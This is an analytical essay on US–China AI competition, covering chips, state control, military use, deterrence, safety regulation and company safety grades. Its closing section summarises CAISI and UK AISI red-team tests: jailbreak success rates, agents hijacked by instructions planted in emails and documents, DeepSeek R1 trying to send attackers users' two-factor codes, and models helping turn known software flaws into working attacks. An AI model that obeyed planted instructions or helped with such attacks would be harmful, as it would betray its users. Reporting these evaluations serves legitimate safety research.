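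The American safeguards also provide a rough test of whether distillation explains much of China's progress. If it does, the developers that relied on it most should slow down when they lose access to Claude and GPT. The reports about Z.ai and Moonshot fit this, but they come from unnamed people. From 2027, the limits on rented chips will make the results harder to interpret, since both measures will affect the same companies.

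The evidence so far suggests that China's progress is partly its own. Chinese developers almost certainly learn from American models, but Epoch's analysis suggests that distillation alone can't make up a tenfold gap in compute. Even Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute, lists Chinese laboratories' talent alongside distillation and loopholes in the chip controls as reasons they are close behind.

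### Dependence in both directions

The American industry also depends on China. China is the largest exporter of AI-related goods, with 18% of the world's exports, according to a study by the insurer Allianz Trade reported in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Taiwan has 12% and Hong Kong 11%. The study defines these goods broadly enough to cover 15% of world trade, so much of this equipment probably has little to do with training models. Export totals can also include foreign parts, such as Korean memory in a server assembled in China.

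Raw materials are harder to replace. China dominates the supply of critical minerals, including the rare earths used in magnets and electronics. The American-led Pax Silica coalition exists to reduce dependence on China for these minerals, according to Financial Express. Even if no Chinese company has a leading model, the Chinese government could slow the construction of American data centres by restricting mineral exports, though this would also hurt Chinese exporters.

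Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. A country can also replace some imports faster than others. A data-centre builder may find another supplier of cables within months, but Huawei has spent years trying to match Nvidia's chips.

Suppose Moonshot trains a model partly on Claude's answers, using rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and then publishes the weights, which a German company downloads. The US government could have stopped the rental, and Anthropic could have blocked the accounts used to collect the answers, but neither can withdraw the model after its release. An analysis of who has power over this model would leave out its developer if it named only American companies. It would also overlook the US government's ability to delay Moonshot's next model if it treated Moonshot as a wholly independent rival. A forecast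 of American AI makes a similar mistake if it counts announced data centres and assumes that China will keep supplying the materials and parts they need.

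## The Chinese state, its companies and its armed forces

The Chinese government can also influence which chips Moonshot buys, who may own it and where it lists its shares. An analyst could treat all Chinese AI companies as one actor if Beijing directed them closely, but that treatment hides most of what they do if Beijing mostly leaves them to compete. How closely Beijing directs the companies also matters for military questions, because the armed forces can use what they make.

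### One laboratory or many

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a single Chinese national project in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The leading Chinese company, the fictional DeepCent, begins as one of several developers and is about six months behind its American rival. In mid-2026, China's leader nationalises AI research. The best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, pool their methods and data, and prepare to move to a guarded zone at a nuclear power station. The collective soon has almost half of China's AI compute and receives over 80% of new chips.

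Such a merger would make China a stronger competitor without any more chips. ChinaTalk very roughly estimates that all Chinese companies together have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute. That is more than the 1.7 million OpenAI had in 2025, but many developers share it. A laboratory with half of it would have 1.4 million, not far below OpenAI's total. A forecaster who assumes that DeepCent exists therefore credits China with a developer that nearly matches OpenAI in compute, which a forecaster looking at the actual companies would not do.

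In early December 2026 there was no public sign of a merger. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were raising money separately and releasing competing models within weeks of one another. *AI 2027* is a scenario and did not claim that events would follow it month by month, but its DeepCent does not match the structure of China's AI industry in 2026.

David Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes brutal competition among about 5,100 companies. Lin, a former CIA analyst, uses the Chinese term "involution" for rivalry so intense that it destroys everyone's profits. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% price cut for V4-Pro. In June 2026, Lin saw no limit to how far prices could fall, though DeepSeek raised its prices considerably that August. The companies also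 poach each other's researchers, which is easy because the leading laboratories are all within a two-hour flight of one another.

Local governments also compete. More than 30 provinces finance their own preferred AI companies, sometimes ones based in another province, and Anhui cites regional competition in its AI plan as the reason for its investments. Because provinces are part of the state, this is evidence of a divided state as much as of a free market. A company that escapes Beijing's attention may still depend on officials in Hefei or Hangzhou.

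The developers also have very different origins. Gul points out that DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Meituan is a food delivery company. He thinks this variety makes surprises more likely. The technology executive Alvin Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that before January 2025, neither the Chinese nor the US government knew much about what DeepSeek had invented. He doesn't say how he knows this, but if he is right, the Chinese government wasn't directing the country's most famous laboratory.

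Graylin argues that Chinese developers released open-weight models for commercial reasons: Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud service, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside developers to build on its models. Some Western writers instead regard open-weight models as a state strategy for winning foreign users. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed supports Graylin's explanation, because a government that relied on free models to spread its influence would have had good reason to object.

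### What Beijing can make a company do

The Chinese government's power over companies is clearest when it stops them from doing something. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators in 2020, Beijing halted a $37 billion share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, and later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. In April 2026, regulators ordered Meta to give up Manus, a developer of AI agents that it had bought for $2 billion four months earlier. Lin reports that China had never before used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed purchase.

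Beijing also restricts what companies can buy. The United States allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, but Chinese companies need their own government's approval to order it. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that at one point in 2026 China had bought none. This policy helps Huawei find customers but slows the laboratories that would rather train on Nvidia's chips. Forecasters who assume the Chinese state only helps AI developers would therefore be too optimistic about those developers.

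State investors can gain influence over a company by buying a stake in it. In 2021, a state investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. In June 2026, DeepSeek was negotiating its first outside investment, $7.35 billion in a round led by the state-backed National AI Fund. Lin thinks DeepSeek chose state-backed investors mainly because they could provide access to scarce compute. DeepSeek's founder still holds an estimated 67%, so those investors can't outvote him, but they could still influence the company if they also supply its chips.

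Besides the duty to register generative models, several laws and party rules apply to companies regardless of who owns them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies need permission to give foreign courts or police data stored in China. Communist Party rules call for a party unit in any organisation with at least three party members. Officials can also restrict travel. They have reportedly advised AI leaders to avoid the United States, and The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports.

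The laws set out what officials may demand but not how often they demand it, and the secrecy clause makes that hard for outsiders to find out. Beijing also doesn't always get its way. Regulators softened their 2023 draft rules on generative AI after companies objected. In 2025 the government began a campaign against "involution", asking industries from electric cars to AI to compete on quality rather than price, but DeepSeek's 75% price cut came the following year. Officials can block a single sale or share listing far more easily than they can change how thousands of companies set their prices.

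Lin wants Washington to judge each company by its actual ties to the state. He suggests looking at how much revenue comes from government contracts, what official posts its leading staff hold or have held, and whether it gives the state abilities that officials can't find elsewhere. The companies would probably differ widely on these measures. Graylin reports that MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad, while Z.ai earns over 60% from installing models on business customers' own machines.

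The Manus case shows that a low score wouldn't protect a company from intervention. The Chinese developers are separate actors in a study of prices or of who publishes models. But an analyst asking whether they might all stop publishing weights at once has to count the government first, because it could order them to stop.

### What Chinese leaders want from AI

Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach AGI. In his account, they want to use AI throughout the economy, including in factories, hospitals, drug research and schools. AI Plus is the latest programme for this. Chan describes several races, for more efficient models, wider adoption and AI in physical machines. Like Ngai and Leung, he attributes China's focus on these partly to scarce compute and capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in three years,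 about $18 billion a year, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan has a more competitive aim, which is for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. China could meet this goal without AGI, and the plan predates ChatGPT by five years, but American officials often cite the goal as proof of a national race. Lin complains that American policy has relied on the plan for nearly a decade.

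China does have a concentrated national project for chips. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine, which prints circuits on chips, though Chan expects practical use to take years. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90% of that market.

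The chip programme shows that the government can organise such an effort when it wants to, which makes the lack of a similar one for AGI more informative. But the programme also makes Chan's account less reassuring for Americans, because the same chips can run a factory's quality checks or train a frontier model. Chinese leaders could therefore change their aim without first building a new industry.

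Some company founders are already aiming for AGI, though the Chinese government's plans don't include it. Chan mentions that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has described AGI as his company's goal since 2023, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Wu Yongming called it only a step towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Founders have reasons to sound ambitious, especially when they are recruiting. But American companies also pursued AGI for years without a government plan for it, so its absence from Chinese plans is better evidence of who will fund the work than of whether anyone will attempt it.

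Both sides understate how hard official statements are to interpret. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. The statement suggests a race to AGI only if the first translation is right; otherwise, it suggests that the government had noticed products like ChatGPT. Spending and chip allocation are better evidence, and they better support Chan's reading.

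### Contracts, papers and weapons

A government can want both economic growth and military power from AI. Chan says only briefly that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. The US Defense Department's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, describes interest in AI for uses such as reconnaissance, uncrewed vehicles, cyber operations and advice to commanders. The department has secret intelligence that readers can't check, and evidence of a strong opponent helps it get money from Congress.

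*Harnessed Lightning*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses purchasing records to estimate how much China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), spend on AI. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) searched more than 66,000 records that the PLA and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI equipment, about one record in 200, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than traditional arms makers.

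A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces and military technology for the economy. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many younger private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. This fits Lin's observation that the policy affects some companies deeply and others barely at all.

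Both samples leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important weapons. They also depend on how the buyer describes the product, since a unit may call ordinary software "intelligent" to get its budget approved. The number of contracts is therefore a poor measure of military strength, but the suppliers' names are useful for identifying which companies work with the PLA.

The PLA can also use commercial models without buying anything. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them against people who already had the weights.

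By 2025, DeepSeek's models had become more popular. That year, Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders mentioning DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms company Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to carry out support tasks by itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but this comparison doesn't measure the quality of the assessments.

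None of these cases shows that DeepSeek helped, because anyone can download its models. But in June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The official cited over 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. Those mentions alone can't prove that DeepSeek willingly helped, for the same reason that ChatBIT doesn't prove that Meta did.

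Research papers and tenders are weak evidence that a weapon is in use. A unit that invites bids may reject them all, a supplier may deliver equipment that fails in bad weather, and a vehicle shown at an arms fair may be the only one built. Contracts for repairs and spare parts would be stronger evidence, because they usually mean that the army already has the equipment. So would manuals for ordinary soldiers and footage of exercises by several regular units. The public evidence clearly shows that the PLA wants AI and is paying for it, but it reveals much less about what PLA units could do with AI in a war.

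The age of a model matters in the American armed forces too. Graylin writes that approving a model for secret American networks can take over 12 months, and that planners of US operations against Iran reportedly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old. If the PLA could immediately use a new Chinese model that was seven months behind the American frontier, its model would be 13 months ahead of the one the American planners used. But Graylin gives no figures for Chinese delays. He notes that the Chinese government reviews models before their public release, but this review doesn't test whether they work on a battlefield.

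### Whether a lead could be decisive

When an analyst includes only American developers, the main military question is what the United States should do with powerful AI. When China is included as a second capable state, each government also has to consider what the other might do before the technology is finished. Many people in Washington hope to avoid that problem by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could resist whoever held it.

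Graylin disputes this idea, arguing that AI has no finish line after which one country has won, and that rivals can reproduce whatever the leader achieves. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He also thinks that denying China chips has failed to preserve the gap, which he puts at two to three months. That is less than half of most measured lags, so his argument is weaker on this point than he suggests. A country with a seven-month lead has more time, but it would still have to achieve a great deal before its rival caught up.

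Nuclear weapons make the task harder. According to the Defense Department's December 2025 report, China had slightly more than 600 warheads in 2024 and was on course for over 1,000 by 2030. If an AI system enabled the United States to disable 99% of 600 warheads, six would remain, each able to destroy much of a city. The American president would also have had to trust a system that nobody had tested in a real war. Graylin doubts that any lead is worth much unless a government is prepared to launch such an attack.

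Believers in decisive advantage can reply that the leader wouldn't need to launch a surprise strike. It could break into the rival's networks, develop better missile defences or grow so much richer that resistance became pointless. These are more plausible than a surprise strike, but most take years, during which the rival can develop its own AI. The reply works only if AI speeds up research so much that the leader's advantage grows.

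It also assumes that the winning government can control its own system. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that he finds it "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, the first country to build one might not benefit from it.

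Graylin prefers to model the contest as a stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma that American strategists tend to assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither competed. In a stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag that feeds them both for a month, while a hunter alone can catch a hare that lasts a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If a month is four weeks, hunting the stag provides more food on average than hunting the hare only when the other hunter is more than 25% likely to join in.

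In this comparison, the United States is chasing the stag of superhuman AI by itself while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. Graylin recommends that both countries take the hares first and hunt the stag together later, once they know more about safety. But the comparison assumes that one hunter can't catch the stag, which believers in decisive advantage deny. Graylin himself thinks a repeated prisoner's dilemma describes security questions better than the stag hunt does. The two games are most useful for showing that the disagreement is about whether one country could build and control superhuman AI alone.

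US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This more modest argument for staying ahead requires only the few months' head start that defenders already have, not a decisive advantage.

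### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a state would wait while a rival gained a decisive advantage. Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang now works for Meta. The three argue that a state close to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would threaten every other state's survival, so a rival would have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much reason to rush to build superintelligence.

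Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. A rival could begin by spying, then covertly interfere with training, then launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb it. They think the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to spell out which acts would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection of them. They also want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and strengthen their own country's industry.

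This argument requires more than one country in the analysis, and it depends heavily on how Chinese AI is organised. In the *AI 2027* scenario, DeepCent has half of China's compute in a few protected places, so it would be a clear target. China actually has dozens of developers. There are fewer useful targets than companies, because only large clusters can train the most advanced models, but some of those clusters are in Johor, Malaysia. To stop a Chinese company's training run there, the United States would have to sabotage a Malaysian data centre, possibly one full of American chips.

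Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first because of something its rival may be about to achieve. Intelligence agencies would have to recognise the danger from outside, and a crucial improvement in training methods might look like routine work. If Graylin is right that both governments missed DeepSeek's progress, they could miss a more important advance or mistake an ordinary one for it.

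Sabotage may also gain China little time. If China is seven months behind, it would have to delay the leading American project by that long just to catch up, while other American companies kept working. Destroying computers doesn't destroy published research or weights that thousands of people have already copied. Each further delay would require another attack on a country with nuclear weapons, which might not see bombing a data centre as a limited act.

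Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that governments will be tempted to sabotage a dangerous project whatever theorists think of the idea, so agreed limits are better than none. That is a good reason for Washington and Beijing to discuss what each would not tolerate, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would keep either from building superintelligence. Someone who expects MAIM to work needs evidence that each side can see the other's progress, stop it and avoid a war, and so far there is little public evidence of any of these.

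### Human control in 2024 and 2026

The US and Chinese governments have said twice that people should stay in control of some uses of force. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024; China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

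Only the American summary includes the two leaders' call for prudent and responsible development of military AI. China seems to have been the less eager side even on nuclear weapons. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* mentions earlier reports that Washington had been pressing a reluctant Beijing, and notes that the Chinese summary leaves the nuclear commitment to the last sentence of its main part. Sullivan called the agreement a starting point that the two militaries would have to work out in detail.

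Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is the Trump administration's name for AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

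Chinese accounts are more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese embassy in Washington used nearly the same words, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. Rediff (2026) printed Bessent's and Xinhua's versions together, and only Bessent's mentions military decisions.

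| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" by AI, or only "major" actions |
| What people must do | Keep control | Be involved |
| American source | Written summary from the White House | Bessent's interview with CNBC |
| Chinese source | Written summary with the same nuclear commitment | Xinhua and the embassy, on AI in general |

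The 2026 understanding covers far more than the 2024 one, if Bessent described it accurately, but it is also much vaguer. He used two different limits in one interview. An AI system that picks targets for a single drone makes a military decision, but probably doesn't launch a major operation. "Involved" could also mean very little. If one officer has to approve 100 targets an hour proposed by a system, the officer has 36 seconds for each and may simply agree every time.

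The nuclear commitment also has a gap, because it covers the decision to fire but not the systems that inform that decision. A general with sole authority to order a launch might still do so because AI software has mistaken a satellite's reflection for an incoming missile.

The PLA also has a reason to keep human involvement brief. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. He warns that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The same pressure would affect American officers who expected a fast Chinese attack.

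KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. His meeting that week with Xi and Vladimir Putin led only to an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks. More than a week after the Shenzhen talks, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Until they do, analysts can cite the understanding as an American account of what the two leaders said to each other, but not as a limit on what either army may build.

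## AI safety rules and testing inside China

China has binding rules for its AI developers, whatever happens to the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. Participants in American debates often assume that China has no such rules and would therefore gain an advantage from any American rule. Most of the Chinese rules control what an AI service may tell the public, and few bear on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Some people who know about the rules nevertheless treat them as proof that Chinese AI is safe.

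### What the law requires of a developer

In July 2023, seven central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, China's main regulation for chatbots and image generators. It took effect that August. A developer's duties begin before release. It must get its training data from lawful sources and normally needs people's consent to use their personal information. It must also write clear rules for the workers who label its data and check samples of their work. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the developer must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

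After release, the developer is responsible for what the service produces. If the developer finds illegal content, it must stop the service from generating that content, correct the model (for example, by further training), and report the matter. It must also handle complaints, try to keep children from becoming addicted, and explain its training data to inspectors. Regulators can suspend the service if the developer refuses to correct violations, and can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

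The regulation covers only services for the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a very capable model and let its staff use it for months without the regulation applying. This is a serious gap, because a thief could steal a model, or its developers could lose control of it, before any customer sees it. Western practice has a similar weakness. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on developers' safety practices, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing ended only after a period of broad internal use.

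The 2023 regulation also requires labels on generated images and video. Separate labelling measures, in force since September 2025, call for both a notice people can see or hear and hidden information in the file. Labels can help people recognise a faked video, but they don't limit what a model can do, and someone determined to deceive people can remove them.

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It raised the penalties for cybersecurity violations, according to Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026). The amendment also added an article on AI that promises support for research and closer monitoring of risks but sets no test that models must pass.

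In March 2026, regulators told organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work. Some high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The newest rules cover services that imitate people, such as virtual companions. Five agencies published them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, they ban content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm, and require providers to spot dangers to users promptly, respond to them, and give users a convenient way to leave the service.

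These rules address a harm that has also led American families to sue OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged suicides and self-harm. Chinese providers now have a national legal duty to intervene, though this doesn't show how well they do so.

### Political content and dangerous capability

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as well as for technical accidents, so a Chinese document about AI "safety" is easy to misread. The 2023 regulation requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. The academics Zou and Zhang conclude that the regulation focuses particularly on the safety and security of information content.

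Some of the content the regulation bans, such as the promotion of terrorism and violence, is dangerous by anyone's standards. But the regulation doesn't require developers to measure whether a model can find software flaws or help design a pathogen. It also doesn't define a level of ability that would make a model too dangerous to release. A model that gives the approved answer to every political question could therefore still be very good at writing malware.

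The TC260-003 standard has the same limitation. Its samples of 4,000 items can show whether a collection of training data contains too much forbidden material, but not whether a model will combine harmless facts about chemistry into instructions for a weapon.

Content controls could still make it easier to regulate dangerous abilities later. A company that already filters answers about Tiananmen could use the same staff and software to filter answers about nerve gas, and officials who review services before launch could also test whether they can help with hacking. Officials have a motive, since the state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned about AI-assisted hacking as well as political threats.

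### What developers promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry association. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for weaknesses and set up teams to manage risks. Such promises are weaker evidence than a company's own published plan, which outsiders can compare with its conduct.

The most detailed Chinese plan comes from outside the leading companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It covers severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. It sets "red lines" that developers should never cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The framework is much closer to what Western laboratories mean by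 frontier safety than anything in the 2023 regulation, but companies don't have to adopt it.

As of June 2026, none of the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index had published its own safety framework. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai a little credit for signing safety commitments, though one of its reviewers dismissed these as "generic". The institute also found some good practices. Z.ai has procedures for responding to incidents and for reducing risks when its own staff use its models. Alibaba has safety staff in the Qwen team and a company-wide security team, and it discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' wishes.

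Published test results are rarer. CAISI notes that Z.ai compared GLM-5.2's coding with Claude's when it launched the model in June, but reported no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or the strength of the model's safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests privately. It is holding back GLM-5.4's weights until it finishes its safety work, which suggests that it does at least some testing before release.

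Chinese researchers as a whole publish more about these subjects than the companies' record suggests. China had 812 papers on responsible AI at a selection of major conferences in 2025, compared with 394 from the United States, according to the AI Index figures in China Innovation Watch. The United States led by 788 to 322 in 2024, and it still has the larger total for 2019 to 2025.

The American count fell by half in one year while the Chinese count rose two and a half times. Research communities seldom change direction that quickly, so part of the swing may come from where researchers submitted their work or which conferences accepted it. "Responsible AI" also covers bias and governance, not only methods for controlling powerful models. The figures show that Chinese researchers work in the field, but a university paper on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, doesn't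 show that DeepSeek uses the method.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, grouped into six areas. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each heading. The Future of Life Institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

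| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

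The Independent reported that the Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades in the previous edition, from December 2025. Z.ai and Alibaba now rank ahead of the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which is new to the index, although neither Chinese company's grade improved. Z.ai fell from D to D- and Alibaba stayed at D-, while xAI dropped from D to F.

A company's score depends partly on how much it discloses. The institute relies mainly on public documents and admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also sent out a 35-question survey, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Answering the survey is one of the ten headings under information sharing. Two others are a G7 reporting scheme and the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and a Chinese company has less reason to join these than an American company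 with a large European business.

The institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a briefing on Chinese law in each area. The briefing seems to have helped the Chinese companies' ratings, since the institute writes that these largely reflect the rules the companies work under rather than their own leadership. It criticises the companies for "complete passivity" in leaving extreme risks to the government.

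Better disclosure in one area wouldn't change the ranking much. If Alibaba's grade for information sharing rose from D to OpenAI's B-, its overall score would rise by about 0.28, to 1.15, still below Meta's. But secrecy also lowers the grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks, because reviewers can't give credit for tests and plans they have never seen.

Language probably matters less. Chinese documents are harder for most of the reviewers to check, but that can't explain why xAI and Mistral did so badly. The current harms area, which includes independent safety benchmarks and reported incidents, depends least on company documents. Z.ai and Alibaba did better there than Meta, and Alibaba's benchmark results surprised the reviewers. DeepSeek's benchmark results were poor, so disclosure alone doesn't explain its low grade.

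A published framework also guarantees less than readers may infer from the scores. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near dangerous thresholds. Outsiders could see this retreat because the companies had published the original pledges, and they can still hold the companies to the commitments in their documents.

### American tests of Chinese models

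Outside tests don't depend on what developers disclose, at least for models that anyone can download. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

Some of the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. With publicly available jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other forbidden uses in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in material the agents read while working for a user. DeepSeek's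 R1 tried to send the attacker a user's two-factor security codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced the evaluation in plainly political terms, with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". But the gap between 5–12% and 95–100% is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The American models tested also included an open-weight one, gpt-oss, so DeepSeek's publishing its weights doesn't by itself explain the weak safeguards.

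CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 had more mixed results. To test hijacking, the researchers placed attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

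The researchers also sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2. It refused most of them, and jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that mentioned no malicious purpose and asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

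CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with only the safeguards built into the model, but it tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the extra filters that their public services use. Z.ai's own service might have refused more requests. CAISI's comparison was still the right one for assessing the risk of misuse, because a hacker who downloads GLM-5.2 bypasses Z.ai's filters and can also remove the model's built-in refusals.

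Moonshot's more capable Kimi K3 didn't refuse to develop attacks either, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The two institutes had few public results for earlier Chinese models to compare it with. A former State Department official points out in Just Security that K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from the British institute, which opened in 2023. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government. The official blames experts who examined American models and gave China "a free pass".

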